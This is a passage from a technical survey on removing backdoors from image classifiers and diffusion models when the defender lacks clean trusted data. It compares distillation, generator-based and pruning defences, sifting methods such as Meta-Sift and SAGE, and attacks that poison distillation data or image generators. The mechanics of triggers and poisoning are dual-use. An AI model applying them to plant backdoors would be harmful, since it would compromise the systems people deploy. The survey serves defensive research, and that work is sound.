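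Accuracy fell by only 1.7 points with Tiny-ImageNet photographs, but by about ten with traffic signs. By contrast, Wei and colleagues found that vanilla fine-tuning on labelled external photographs gave accuracy 12.3 points lower than fine-tuning on held-out CIFAR-10 images. The set-ups differ, but a plausible reason for the gap is that labelled fine-tuning forces the network to fit the new photographs, while distillation only trains the student to respond to them as the teacher does. Using the teacher's full probabilities helps. When Pang and colleagues used only the teacher's top answer as the label, accuracy with Tiny-ImageNet fell to 88.77%, which makes sense because those pictures belong to none of the ten classes.

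The ASR varied much more from attack to attack. Blended survived removal with Tiny-ImageNet images, and WaNet survived removal with traffic signs. Pang and colleagues suggest that some unfamiliar images happen to resemble a trigger. The Blended trigger here is random noise, and pictures from the internet may also contain faint noise. Circular and triangular signs may produce the same response as WaNet's warp. Pang and colleagues did not test either explanation directly, but using more images from either ImageNet collection raised the ASR for Blended, SIG and WaNet, which is consistent with the first explanation.

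Adding more images did not help, but with the total fixed at 2,000, the ASR tended to fall as the images covered more classes, while accuracy hardly changed. A defender who has to use pictures from elsewhere should therefore collect many kinds. The pictures still have to be free of the trigger. Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) criticise this assumption in *Clean and Compact* because nobody can guarantee it for data gathered from other sources.

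### Images made to order

A defender with no images can train a generator to produce some for distillation. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from adversarial distillation. The generator learns to make images on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ, and the student then learns to match the teacher on those images. With enough repetition, this brings the student close to the teacher over the whole space of possible inputs.

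That space includes triggered inputs. A student without the backdoor disagrees with its teacher most on those inputs, so a generator trained to find disagreement can end up producing them, and the student then learns the backdoor. When Yan and colleagues ran adversarial distillation alone against many patch triggers, the student's ASR averaged 50% and reached as high as 98% with some triggers.

Their method, DHBE, adds a second generator to counter this:

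1. The student begins as a copy of the backdoored teacher.
2. The sample generator turns random numbers into images x and trains to increase the difference between the teacher's outputs T(x) and the student's outputs S(x).
3. The trigger generator produces a 5×5 patch p and trains to find the patch that changes the student's outputs most.
4. The student trains to minimise ‖T(x) − S(x)‖₁ + λ‖S(x) − S(x + p)‖₁, with λ = 0.1.

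The first term trains the student to copy everything the teacher does, including the backdoor. The second penalises any strong reaction to a small patch. Training runs for 15,000 rounds of three student updates each, which takes about six hours on a 2018 consumer graphics card.

Yan and colleagues tested BadNets, the label-consistent attack and Trojan on CIFAR-10 with patches of 2×2, 3×3 and 5×5 pixels. They compared DHBE with methods that had clean images. They also gave two of these the correct target class: Neural Cleanse and generative distribution modelling (GDM), which recovers a range of possible triggers. The last three columns cover only BadNets, with the same trigger pasted into the image once, four times or nine times.

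| Method | Clean images | Accuracy (%) | ASR, all attacks (%) | One trigger | Four triggers | Nine triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 94.95 | 87.31 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 90.57 | 14.31 | 2.24 | 31.14 | 60.50 |
| NAD | 2,000 | 90.62 | 3.60 | 3.57 | 40.11 | 62.24 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 | 93.43 | 19.66 | 8.66 | 39.44 | 72.12 |
| GDM | 1,000 | 94.19 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 3.32 | 11.63 |
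| DHBE | none | 94.27 | 1.59 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1.20 |

Repeating the trigger exposed the same weakness as the retraining tests. One patch can fail to set off the backdoor but still affect the network slightly, and the effects of several patches add up to a successful attack. This remaining effect was smallest with DHBE. GDM nearly matched DHBE's accuracy and had a lower ASR across all the attacks, so 1,000 clean images and knowledge of the target class helped about as much as DHBE's six hours of computing.

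DHBE lost more accuracy on harder datasets. On Mini-ImageNet with 5×5 patches, accuracy fell from 68.51% to 64.29%. On a network that recognises 100 faces, the attack success rate after DHBE was 6.49% for 3×3 patches and 0.01% for 5×5 patches.

A more serious limit is that Yan and colleagues assume a trigger changes an image far less than turning one class into another would. They measure this as the sum of all the pixel changes, and estimate the distance between the two closest CIFAR-10 classes, cats and dogs, at about 283. A 5×5 patch in three colours changes an image by at most 75. A whole picture blended in at a weight of 0.2, as in several tests of the Blended attack, can change an image by up to 0.2 × 3,072, or 614. A student trained to ignore changes that large might also stop telling cats from dogs. Yan and colleagues tested only patches, and in their conclusion they claim a solution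 only for patch backdoors.

### A diffusion model's own samples

A backdoored generative model can supply its own training images, as long as the trigger is absent when it generates them. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) applied this to diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The attacker's trigger is a pattern, such as a white square, that makes the model produce a picture the attacker chose when it is added to the starting noise. Without the pattern, the model produces ordinary images, which can serve as training data.

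Elijah first reconstructs the trigger, which takes no images at all. The attack works by shifting the average of the starting noise and carrying that shift through every denoising step. Elijah therefore looks for a pattern τ that minimises

‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

where M is the model's network, ε is random noise, T is the first denoising step and λ is 0.5. It then generates 16 images with τ added to the noise. If these are nearly identical, the model probably has a backdoor.

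To remove the backdoor, the defender keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains the original on three losses. The first makes the model's output on noise with τ match the frozen copy's output on plain noise. The second keeps the model's output on plain noise unchanged. The third is the ordinary diffusion training loss on clean images, which are either 10% of the real training data or the same number of images generated by the backdoored model.

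In three comparisons on models with different triggers or target pictures, real and generated images gave overlapping attack success rate (ASR) curves and similar changes in image quality. Fine-tuning on the 10% of real data alone left the ASR close to 100%. Removing the backdoor therefore depended on the reconstructed trigger, while the clean images mainly limited the damage to image quality.

They were still necessary. With only the first two losses, the attacker's trigger stopped working within 20 updates, but Elijah's search then found a different trigger that still produced the target picture. Longer training might have fixed this, but An and colleagues expected it to reduce image quality.

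Across 296 backdoored models, Elijah lowered the ASR by 99% on average. An and colleagues measure quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. The FID rose by 3% on average, but one group of models, whose FID fell by 31%, pulled this average down. In two other groups, it rose by 17%.

A classifier does not output samples, so its defender would need a separate generator, which may also have a backdoor. Synthetic images can also bring back the original backdoor if the suspect network is the teacher. Phan and colleagues generated 5,120 images from CIFAR-10 classifiers and used them to distil from the backdoored network without first weakening the backdoor. The attack success rate was still between 78.88% and 99.88% on four attacks.

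### Pruning with the weights alone

Pruning can go further and use no inputs, real or generated. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that a small trigger has to produce a large effect, so the channels that carry it should be unusually sensitive to their input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For channel k in layer l, it has the upper bound

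‖F_k⁽ˡ⁾‖ ≤ ‖w_k⁽ˡ⁾‖ · σ(W⁽¹⁾) · σ(W⁽²⁾) · … · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where w_k⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights leading into the channel, W⁽ⁱ⁾ the weights of layer i, and σ(W) is the most that W can stretch any vector. Everything in the bound comes from the weights.

All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) computes one value per channel from these weights and removes every channel whose value is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u = 3, it would remove channels above 1.6. The procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

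Zheng and colleagues tested this reasoning on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor by measuring how much each channel's activation changed when they added the real trigger. Most channels with extreme changes also had an unusually high bound. They then compared CLP with methods that used 1% clean data (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet). The averages below cover seven attacks on each dataset.

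| Method | CIFAR-10: ASR / accuracy (%) | Tiny-ImageNet: ASR / accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.72 / 94.03 | 97.47 / 63.43 |
| Fine-tuning, 1% clean data | 36.07 / 92.47 | 55.93 / 58.91 |
| ANP, 1% clean data | 18.23 / 92.54 | 17.62 / 60.91 |
| CLP, no data | 2.81 / 93.36 | 1.89 / 62.39 |

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, ANP and NAD have identical accuracy and ASR, to two decimal places, for three of the seven attacks, so some entries are probably copying errors. This does not affect CLP's own figures.

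The method's weak point is its threshold u, which a defender with no data cannot tune because they cannot measure accuracy or ASR. If u is too low, the method removes ordinary channels as well as backdoored ones, and if it is too high, the backdoor stays in place. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny-ImageNet, and found that 3 to 4 worked for most architectures on CIFAR-10. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on the other networks.

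Phan and colleagues tested CLP again on ResNet-18 networks with a 10% poisoning rate, the same as in the original work. As in the original tests, ASR was low after CLP, averaging 2.35% across six attacks on CIFAR-10. But accuracy fell by 4.4 points, against 0.67 in the original tests. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 500 training images for each, accuracy fell from 70.05% to 51.37%. That loss is too large to ignore, even though Phan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, a different threshold might have done better, and their results for other architectures contain repeated entries for CLP.

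### Repairing what pruning damages

Clean and Compact, a rival to CLP, scales down suspicious parts of the network instead of deleting them as CLP does. It factorises each convolutional layer into components, each with a singular value that gives its strength. Phan and colleagues observed that the strongest components account for much of the difference between the network's reactions to triggered and clean images, so their method reduces any component that is much stronger than the rest. The defender can also drop the weakest components to make the network smaller.

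This step alone left an ASR of 14.29% for BadNets and 10.83% for Blended, so a repair stage follows:

1. The defender optimises 5,120 synthetic images until the purified network assigns them to their intended classes and their activations match the averages and variances that the network stored during training.
2. For each image, the defender finds a small change that misleads the purified network. Many of the changed images end up in the target class, so they can stand in for triggered images.
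3. The purified network trains to agree with the backdoored one on the synthetic images and to disagree with it on the changed ones. Only its normalisation layers change.

The third step addresses the same problem as DHBE's second generator, which is that the most accurate network to copy also contains the backdoor. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the final network had an ASR of 2.18% and lost 1.92 points of accuracy. Clean and Compact averaged 91.82% accuracy, only 0.39 points above NAD's 91.43%, although Phan and colleagues claim a lead of at least two points over methods that use 1% clean data. On CIFAR-100, the network lost three points of accuracy on average and 4.9 points for the input-aware attack.

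Another way to recover accuracy is to merge the pruned network with the backdoored original. Optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch, determines which neurons to combine across the two networks. The merged network is meant to have the original's accuracy and the pruned copy's low ASR, but merging may also restore part of the backdoor.

### How the substitutes compare with a trusted set

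The next table lists what each substitute needs and where it did badly. All figures except Elijah's are for CIFAR-10. Each ASR is from directly after purification, without the retraining test that brought back so many backdoors.

| Substitute | What the defender needs | Accuracy lost (points) | ASR left (%) | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images of the same kind | 2,500 trigger-free images | 1.15 | 3.74 | WaNet, 9.86% ASR |
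| Unlabelled images from elsewhere | 20,000 varied, trigger-free images | 0.75 | 9.71 | WaNet, 22.60% ASR. With 2,500 less varied images, Blended kept 61.75% |
| Generated images, DHBE | Hours of computing | 0.68 | 1.59 | Tested on patches only. Lost 4.2 points on Mini-ImageNet |
| A diffusion model's own samples, Elijah | As many samples as 10% of the training set | Image quality 3% worse on average | ASR 99% lower | A new trigger worked when the defender used no clean or generated images |
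| Pruning from weights, CLP | A suitable threshold | 0.67, or 4.4 in the rival test | 2.81, or 2.35 | Lost 18.7 points on CIFAR-100 |
| Scaling and synthetic repair, Clean and Compact | Activation statistics stored in the network | 1.92 | 2.18 | Lost 4.9 points on CIFAR-100 against the input-aware attack |

On CIFAR-10, most of these results are about as good as NFT's with 500 labelled images. But most of the comparisons in the data-free papers are with fine-tuning, NAD and ANP, which do poorly with 500 images. Newer methods do better with fewer images. With only 100 labelled images, Yang and colleagues got slightly better results than any data-free method in the table, although their backdoored networks may have been easier to repair.

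A defender also needs a few images to see whether purification has ruined the network. Even a rough check can catch the worst cases. If CLP has reduced a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 70% to 51%, 100 labelled images are enough to reveal the damage, because the estimate has a standard error of about five points.

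## What if the trusted set is itself poisoned, and how can a clean one be found?

A few triggered images in the trusted set can stop a purification method from working. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) planted a BadNets backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier by poisoning 5% of GTSRB. With no defence, the backdoor's ASR was 97.4%. They then ran I-BAU and Neural Cleanse with 1,000 trusted images, first all clean and then with a few of the attacker's images mixed in.

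| Method | ASR with a clean set (%) | Poisoned images among the 1,000 | ASR with the contaminated set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 12.58 | 8 | 81.82 |
| Neural Cleanse | 18.83 | 30 | 62.67 |

Both methods add a reconstructed trigger to some of the trusted images, and each of these images trains the network to ignore the trigger. An image from the attacker carries the real trigger and the target label, so it trains the network to respond to the trigger.

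Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to the number of images each one alters. I-BAU adds its trigger to fewer trusted images than Neural Cleanse does, so a few poisoned images can outweigh them. They did not test this explanation, for example by making I-BAU alter more images. The poisoned images probably also have a disproportionate effect, because as the backdoor weakens, the network starts to make large errors on them. These errors cause large updates, while most clean images still cause small ones.

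The experiment tested each method with only one contaminated set, one containing 8 poisoned images and the other 30. I-BAU did worse even though its set had fewer poisoned images, so it is the more fragile of the two. The results do not show how many poisoned images it takes for either method to fail, or whether two or three would already do harm.

Some other defences are even more sensitive, and some much less. A detector that recognises poisoned images by their frequency patterns caught 99.95% of them when it learned from 100 clean images, but only 3.11% when one of the hundred was poisoned. MW-Net, which trains networks on badly labelled data by weighting each example, still worked with 20 wrong labels among its 100 trusted images. Its accuracy fell from 91.18% to 81.84%, about 12 points above training with no defence.

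Zeng and colleagues did not run this test on vanilla fine-tuning. Poisoned images in the trusted set would probably have little effect at first, because the backdoored network already gives them the attacker's label. Once training began to damage the backdoor, the loss on these images would rise and training would restore the backdoor. A few poisoned examples can bring back a backdoor after purification in the same way. If this is right, contamination would do the most harm to fine-tuning that is aggressive enough to have removed the backdoor with a clean set.

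### How many poisoned images a random draw contains

The easiest place to get trusted images is the training set. If the attacker poisoned a share p of it and the defender draws n images at random, the draw contains np poisoned images on average. The chance that it contains none, shown in the table, is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Images drawn | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 60% |
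| 50 | 95% | 78% | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% | practically 0 |

To keep the chance of drawing any poisoned image below 5%, the defender can draw only about 0.05/p images, where p is the poisoning rate. That is 50 images at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 10 at 0.5% and one at 5%. The defender does not know p, so they can only guess this limit.

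The expected share of poison is p for a draw of any size, but a larger draw is more likely to contain some poison. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a draw of 1,000 images holds about 50 poisoned ones, far more than the eight that defeated I-BAU. The chance that a draw of that size holds eight or more is about 78% at a rate of 1% and about 13% at 0.5%.

Drawing the same number of images from each class does not avoid the problem, because an attacker who relabels images puts all of them in the target class. At a 5% rate on CIFAR-10, the attacker adds 2,500 poisoned images to a class that has 5,000 of its own, so a third of the images with that label are poisoned. A set with one image per class then has a one in three chance of containing a poisoned image, and a set with five per class has an 87% chance.

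### What people miss when they check by hand

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could identify poisoned images. They made 16 datasets, one per attack, each with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 100 were poisoned. They hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each dataset. Each inspector saw every image in one dataset with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

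The inspectors mistakenly rejected 9.13% of the clean images. The table's last column uses this rate and the share of poisoned images they missed to estimate what fraction of their approved images would be poisoned.

| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Poisoned images missed | Poison among approved images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 1 | 8.33% | about 1.0% |
| The image and the label | 10 | 10.8% | about 1.3% |
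| Only the image (clean-label) | 5 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

Inspectors found most of the relabelled images, because a frog labelled "dog" looks wrong even when the trigger is invisible. But the poison they missed would make up more of the approved set than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU, although that figure comes from a different dataset. Checking would help more against rarer poison. If 1% of the images were poisoned and the inspectors missed the same proportion of them, about 0.12% of the approved images would be poisoned.

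Human inspection was barely better than chance against clean-label attacks. Inspectors missed over 86% of the poison, while rejecting a tenth of the images at random would miss 90%. The poisoned images are correctly labeled, so the only clue is a slight alteration to a picture 32 pixels wide. Zeng and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, so their results don't show how well people would do with larger photographs.

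A small trusted set at least allows slower checks. Karim and colleagues removed backdoors with one image per class, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about ten points. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, that means ten images, few enough to trace each one back to its source, which doesn't require seeing the trigger.

### Automatic filters that do worse than chance

Zeng and colleagues also tried five existing methods for spotting unusual data. Each method scores how suspicious every image is, and the defender keeps the 100 least suspicious images of each class. The table shows how many of the 100 images kept from the target class were clean. In targeted label flipping, the attacker relabels cats as dogs. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor, and Poison Frogs is a clean-label attack that makes the network misclassify one chosen image without any trigger.

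| Filter, with what it finds suspicious | Label flipping | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Distance from the class's average image | 92 | 90 | 90 | 63 |
| Distance from a typical image reconstructed from the network | 93.3 | 0 | 72.7 | 62 |
| Features far out along the main direction of variation | 82.7 | 94 | 87 | 76 |
| Low loss early in training | 69 | 82 | 92.4 | 67 |
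| Strong influence on the training loss | 72 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

The filter did worse than random choice in half of these 20 tests, and none of them produced a clean set. Against Narcissus, the second filter kept only poisoned images.

A filter that suits one attack can backfire on another, as filtering by early loss shows. Networks often learn a backdoor faster than the ordinary task, so this filter keeps only images whose loss is still high after five passes through the training data. But mislabelled images also have a high loss. When Zeng and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of CIFAR-10, about 90% of the images the filter kept were mislabelled.

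### Meta-Sift's search for a clean half

Zeng and colleagues' own filter, Meta-Sift, uses a more general property of poison. A network trained only on clean data should make large errors on poisoned data, because it has never met the trigger or the wrong labels. Meta-Sift therefore looks for a way to divide the dataset D into a training part B and a remainder so that a network trained on B has the highest possible loss on the remainder:

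max over B of Σ L(θ*(B), z) for z in D∖B, where θ*(B) = argmin over θ of Σ L(θ, z) for z in B

This is a two-level problem. The inner level trains a network with weights θ on B, and the outer level chooses B according to how badly that network does on the rest of the dataset. B must contain the same number of images from each class and at least half of the dataset. Without the minimum size, B could consist of poisoned images, since a network trained on them also does badly on clean images.

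An exact solution would require training a network for every possible B. Meta-Sift approximates it:

1. It trains a network on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. In a second pass, a small extra network turns each image's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. For each batch, Meta-Sift takes a trial training step with these weights and adjusts the extra network so that the images it leaves out have a higher loss. It then takes the real step with the new weights.
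3. It repeats the first two steps from five random starts, which gives five pairs of networks.
4. Each pair scores a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image. The images with the highest average score in each class become the trusted set.

On CIFAR-10 this takes about 500 seconds on one graphics card. The alterations in the last step help because they usually don't change the network's answer on a clean image but may change its answer on a poisoned one.

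In every main test, Meta-Sift chose 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. These tests covered 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, 11 on GTSRB, nine on a set of celebrity faces and nine on each of three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, with three runs each. Meta-Sift also chose no poisoned images on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the images in the attacked classes were poisoned. At 50%, between 12% and 32% of the images it chose from those classes were poisoned.

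This last limit is easier to reach than it sounds, because it applies to each class, not only to the whole dataset. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, relabelled images make up about half of the target class. Many purification tests on CIFAR-10 use this rate, so a defender in those tests could not have relied on Meta-Sift to supply the trusted set.

The trusted set also has to stay small. Against a BadNets attack at a 5% rate on CIFAR-10, the largest poison-free set Meta-Sift could choose had 1,550 images with one pair of networks, 5,170 with five pairs and 5,330 with ten. The largest had only 280 images when Meta-Sift scored unaltered images, and 150 when vertical flips were the only alteration. On GTSRB, precision against Narcissus stayed high only up to about 2,000 images. A defender cannot find this limit without knowing which images are poisoned.

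The sifted images worked well as a trusted set. The table gives the average ASR over five attacks on GTSRB, with 1,000 trusted images from different sources.

| Source of the trusted set | Neural Cleanse: ASR (%) | I-BAU: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.43 | 98.43 |
| Random draw from the poisoned training set | 64.63 | 96.09 |
| Random draw from clean data | 17.90 | 11.36 |
| Meta-Sift's choice from the poisoned training set | 16.41 | 6.66 |

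I-BAU with a random draw from the training set was hardly better than no defence. Sifted images did slightly better than random clean ones, perhaps because images that still score highly after cropping and blurring help the methods reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse's reconstructed triggers did fit slightly better with sifted images (average loss 0.277, against 0.332). The comparison covers only attack success rate (ASR), so it does not show whether sifted images preserve clean accuracy as well as a random clean set does.

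Zeng and colleagues then attacked their own method. In one test, they altered the poisoned images until the five scoring pairs from an earlier run ranked them above the clean ones, so those pairs chose only poisoned images for the target class. When they trained new pairs on the altered dataset, as a real defender would, all 1,000 chosen images were clean again. The alteration cut the ASR of Narcissus, one of the three attacks they tried, from 100% to below 10%. The BadNets result is more informative because that attack still worked after the alteration, with an ASR of 91.64%. Zeng and colleagues designed the method and ran all of these tests themselves, and they describe a successful attack on Meta-Sift as an open problem.

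### PAD-FT, which trusts the network's own confidence

Some defences choose their trusted images as part of the purification. *PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) uses the backdoored network's loss to choose them, keeping the training images in each class with the lowest symmetric cross-entropy. This loss averages the usual cross-entropy with a version that swaps prediction and label. PAD-FT keeps 2,500 images in total, which is 250 per class on CIFAR-10 and 25 on CIFAR-100.

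PAD-FT first uses the chosen images to cap the activations in each layer, because triggers tend to cause abnormally high ones. It sets each cap as low as possible without changing the network's answers on these images much. It then retrains only the final layer on the same images. The table gives averages over BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
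|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.27 → 8.77 | 92.52 → 83.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 96.83 → 7.37 | 92.03 → 85.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 89.33 → 0.10 | 70.64 → 61.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 95.13 → 0.30 | 69.24 → 54.18 |

These are large losses of accuracy. With 2,500 images known to be clean, D3 kept accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10 and left a lower ASR. On CIFAR-100, the limits on activations had already removed the backdoor, and retraining the final layer lowered accuracy further in all six tests. The layer may have overfitted, since it had only 25 images per class.

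PAD-FT's choice of images is also open to doubt because it treats a low loss as a sign that an image is clean, whereas the early-loss filter treats it as a sign of poison. A network that has learned the backdoor thoroughly can have a very low loss on triggered images too. Xu, Gu and Sakurai do not say how many of the 2,500 images were poisoned. As they enlarged the set in tests against BadNets, accuracy and ASR both improved and then got worse, and they attribute the decline to poisoned images entering the larger sets. If they are right, this is indirect evidence that contamination also harms plain fine-tuning, at least when it retrains only the final layer.

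### MeCa, which trains a new network instead

A defender who has the whole training set can also abandon the suspect network. In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose MeCa, which needs no trusted set. It relies on their observation that when they changed a random patch of an image in the way that most disturbs a backdoored network, the network's answer usually changed less on poisoned images than on clean ones. The trigger is such a strong cue that it dominates the rest of the picture.

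1. The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset and measures how much its answer to each image changes after the disturbance.
2. MeCa takes the images with the largest changes as probably clean. It makes the network unlearn them, by training in reverse, and continues ordinary training on the rest.
3. After several rounds, the network still recognises the trigger but has forgotten most of the ordinary task. MeCa marks every image that it now misclassifies as clean.
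4. The defender trains a new network on the images marked as clean.

The disturbance test in the second step separates the two groups only roughly, but the defender needs just a few clean images from it to start the third step.

Across five attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, MeCa lowered the average ASR from 88.36% to 0.53% on CIFAR-10 and to 0.22% on CIFAR-100, with less than two points of accuracy lost on either. On Imagenette, a set of 9,469 larger photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 94.14% to 70.20%. Pu and colleagues think this is because the dataset is small, so discarding some of its images hurts training more.

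Pu and colleagues support the observation with a theorem that poisoned images resist disturbance, but it applies only as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. They tested poisoning rates of 5% to 20%, so the evidence at those rates comes from the experiments. The starting networks were also weak, averaging about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Many of the ASRs are exactly 0.00%, lower than a network without a backdoor usually scores. Their own network, trained with MeCa on unpoisoned data, had an ASR of 0.66%. Like PAD-FT, the paper does not report the purity of the images it selected, so other researchers would have to measure how much of the result comes from good sifting.

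### SAGE, which learns from confirmed poison

Trusted sets usually contain only examples that someone has judged clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, point out that an inspection careful enough to confirm clean examples will also find some poisoned ones, and that most defences throw these away. A confirmed poisoned example shows what the particular attack looks like, whereas clean examples show only what normal data looks like, which makes everything unusual suspect.

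A few dozen examples are too few to train a classifier that separates poison from clean data. SAGE therefore fits nothing to them. It uses a ResNet-18 trained beforehand on CIFAR-100 to turn each image i into features zᵢ, and compares them with the features of every verified image j. The poison score is a weighted average of the verdicts:

sᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(zᵢ, zⱼ))

Here gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim is the cosine similarity, and τ sets how much weight the closest examples get. Suppose there is one verified image of each kind, τ is 10, and a new image has a similarity of 0.9 to the poisoned one and 0.7 to the clean one. The weights are e⁹ and e⁷, so the score is 0.88. Han and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 with the same rule, predicting each image's class from its similarity to other labelled images, so that similar images would end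 up close together.

Han and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks, the kind that human inspectors miss. Three of these have no trigger and aim to make the network misclassify one chosen image. In every such test on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and kept the ASR at or below 5%, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. The other four are clean-label backdoors. They report that SAGE was the only defence to suppress these without discarding too much data. One competitor had a clearly lower ASR, but it removed so many images that the network's accuracy was below 50%. They also report that spreading the verified clean examples across the classes matters more than having many of them.

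SAGE cleans a training set and does not repair a network, but it could supply the trusted set for a repair method. If at most 20 poisoned images remain among some 49,000, a random draw of 500 has at least an 81% chance of being entirely clean. Before cleaning, with 1% of the images poisoned, the chance was 0.7%. The 81% estimate uses results for attacks without a trigger, and a backdoor attack might leave more poisoned images behind.

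The difficult part is getting the first confirmed examples. Han and colleagues suggest finding them through forensic work, incident response and expert review. A defender who only vaguely suspects a downloaded network has none of these, and usually does not have the network's training set either.

### Poison that arrives with outside data

A defender without the training set has to get images elsewhere, and those images can also be poisoned. Two recent attacks get past safeguards that a defender might reasonably rely on.

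The first safeguard is knowledge distillation from a clean teacher. Poisoned labels should then do little harm, because the teacher doesn't respond to the trigger and predicts the true class, which the student learns to match. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for ordinary poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% to almost zero as the student was made to rely less on the labels and more on the teacher.

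They then poisoned the data with altered images that the clean teacher already puts in the target class, so the teacher's answers support the trigger instead of contradicting it. With the most effective alterations, the student's ASR was 97% or more, compared with 3% to 4% after distillation on clean data, and its accuracy was no lower. On ten classes of ImageNet, with a different kind of alteration, the ASR rose from 7% to 94%. Success depended heavily on the alteration, and the weakest gave an ASR of only 6% to 13%.

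Ma and colleagues state the poisoning rate as a share of one class, which makes the amounts of poison look larger than they are. Their lowest rate, 10%, still gave an ASR of about 75%. In CIFAR-10, that rate is 500 images, or 1% of the dataset. They measured the ASR only on triggered images of that one source class, so the backdoor is narrower than most of those in purification tests.

These images pass an obvious check for outside data, which is to keep only images whose labels match the predictions of a network known to be clean. Ma and colleagues suggest rejecting images whose predicted class changes under small transformations, but they did not test this.

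The second safeguard, generating the images instead of collecting them, can fail if the generator is poisoned. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, studied image generators that an attacker has trained on triggered pictures of one class. The generator learns the trigger as a feature of that class and reproduces it. Ordinary requests then produce ordinary-looking pictures with correct labels, and a classifier trained on them acquires the backdoor. This is a clean-label attack, so inspecting the images is unlikely to reveal it.

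On CIFAR-10, with a generator trained from scratch, the classifiers had an ASR of about 60% to almost 100% across five triggers. The attack was much harder with the large pre-trained generators that people download. After simple fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, one trigger gave an ASR of only 2.5%, because the model compresses images and smooths away fine detail. Lu and colleagues report that a redesigned trigger and a different training objective raised the ASR substantially.

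Both attacks targeted ordinary classifiers trained on the poisoned data, whereas a defender would use the data to repair a network that already has a backdoor. New poison with a different trigger does not protect the old backdoor, but it may add a second one. If the same attacker supplied both the network and the generator, the two triggers could match, and every generated image of the target class would strengthen the backdoor. In a balanced set of 2,500 images generated for CIFAR-10, that could be 250 images, or 10%.

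### From the training set or from somewhere else?

Poisoned images in the trusted set do the most harm when they come from the training set, because they carry the trigger that purification has to remove. A separate source is unlikely to contain that trigger unless the attacker controls it too. Separately collected images also tend to move the network further from its backdoored state, but training images preserve accuracy better.

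The training set matches the network's task, and Meta-Sift can choose a thousand or more images from it in minutes if the attacker has poisoned less than half of every class. Defenders rarely collect that many by hand. But a defender who has the training set also has alternatives to purification, such as MeCa or cleaning the data and retraining, so sifting out a trusted set makes the most sense when retraining would cost too much.

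Public image collections fall between the two. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale set of captioned images, by buying expired domain names that the dataset links to. If that poison were spread evenly, a random draw of 1,000 images would be free of it about 90% of the time. But an attacker would have no reason to spread it evenly, and concentrating it on pictures of stop signs could contaminate a trusted set for a traffic-sign network far more heavily than the overall rate suggests.

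Photographs that the defender takes are the hardest for an attacker to tamper with. Taking several per class is a few days' work for ten classes, or for the 43 kinds of German traffic sign. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, even one photograph per class is a large project, and NFT's loss of accuracy with one image per class suggests that one would not be enough.
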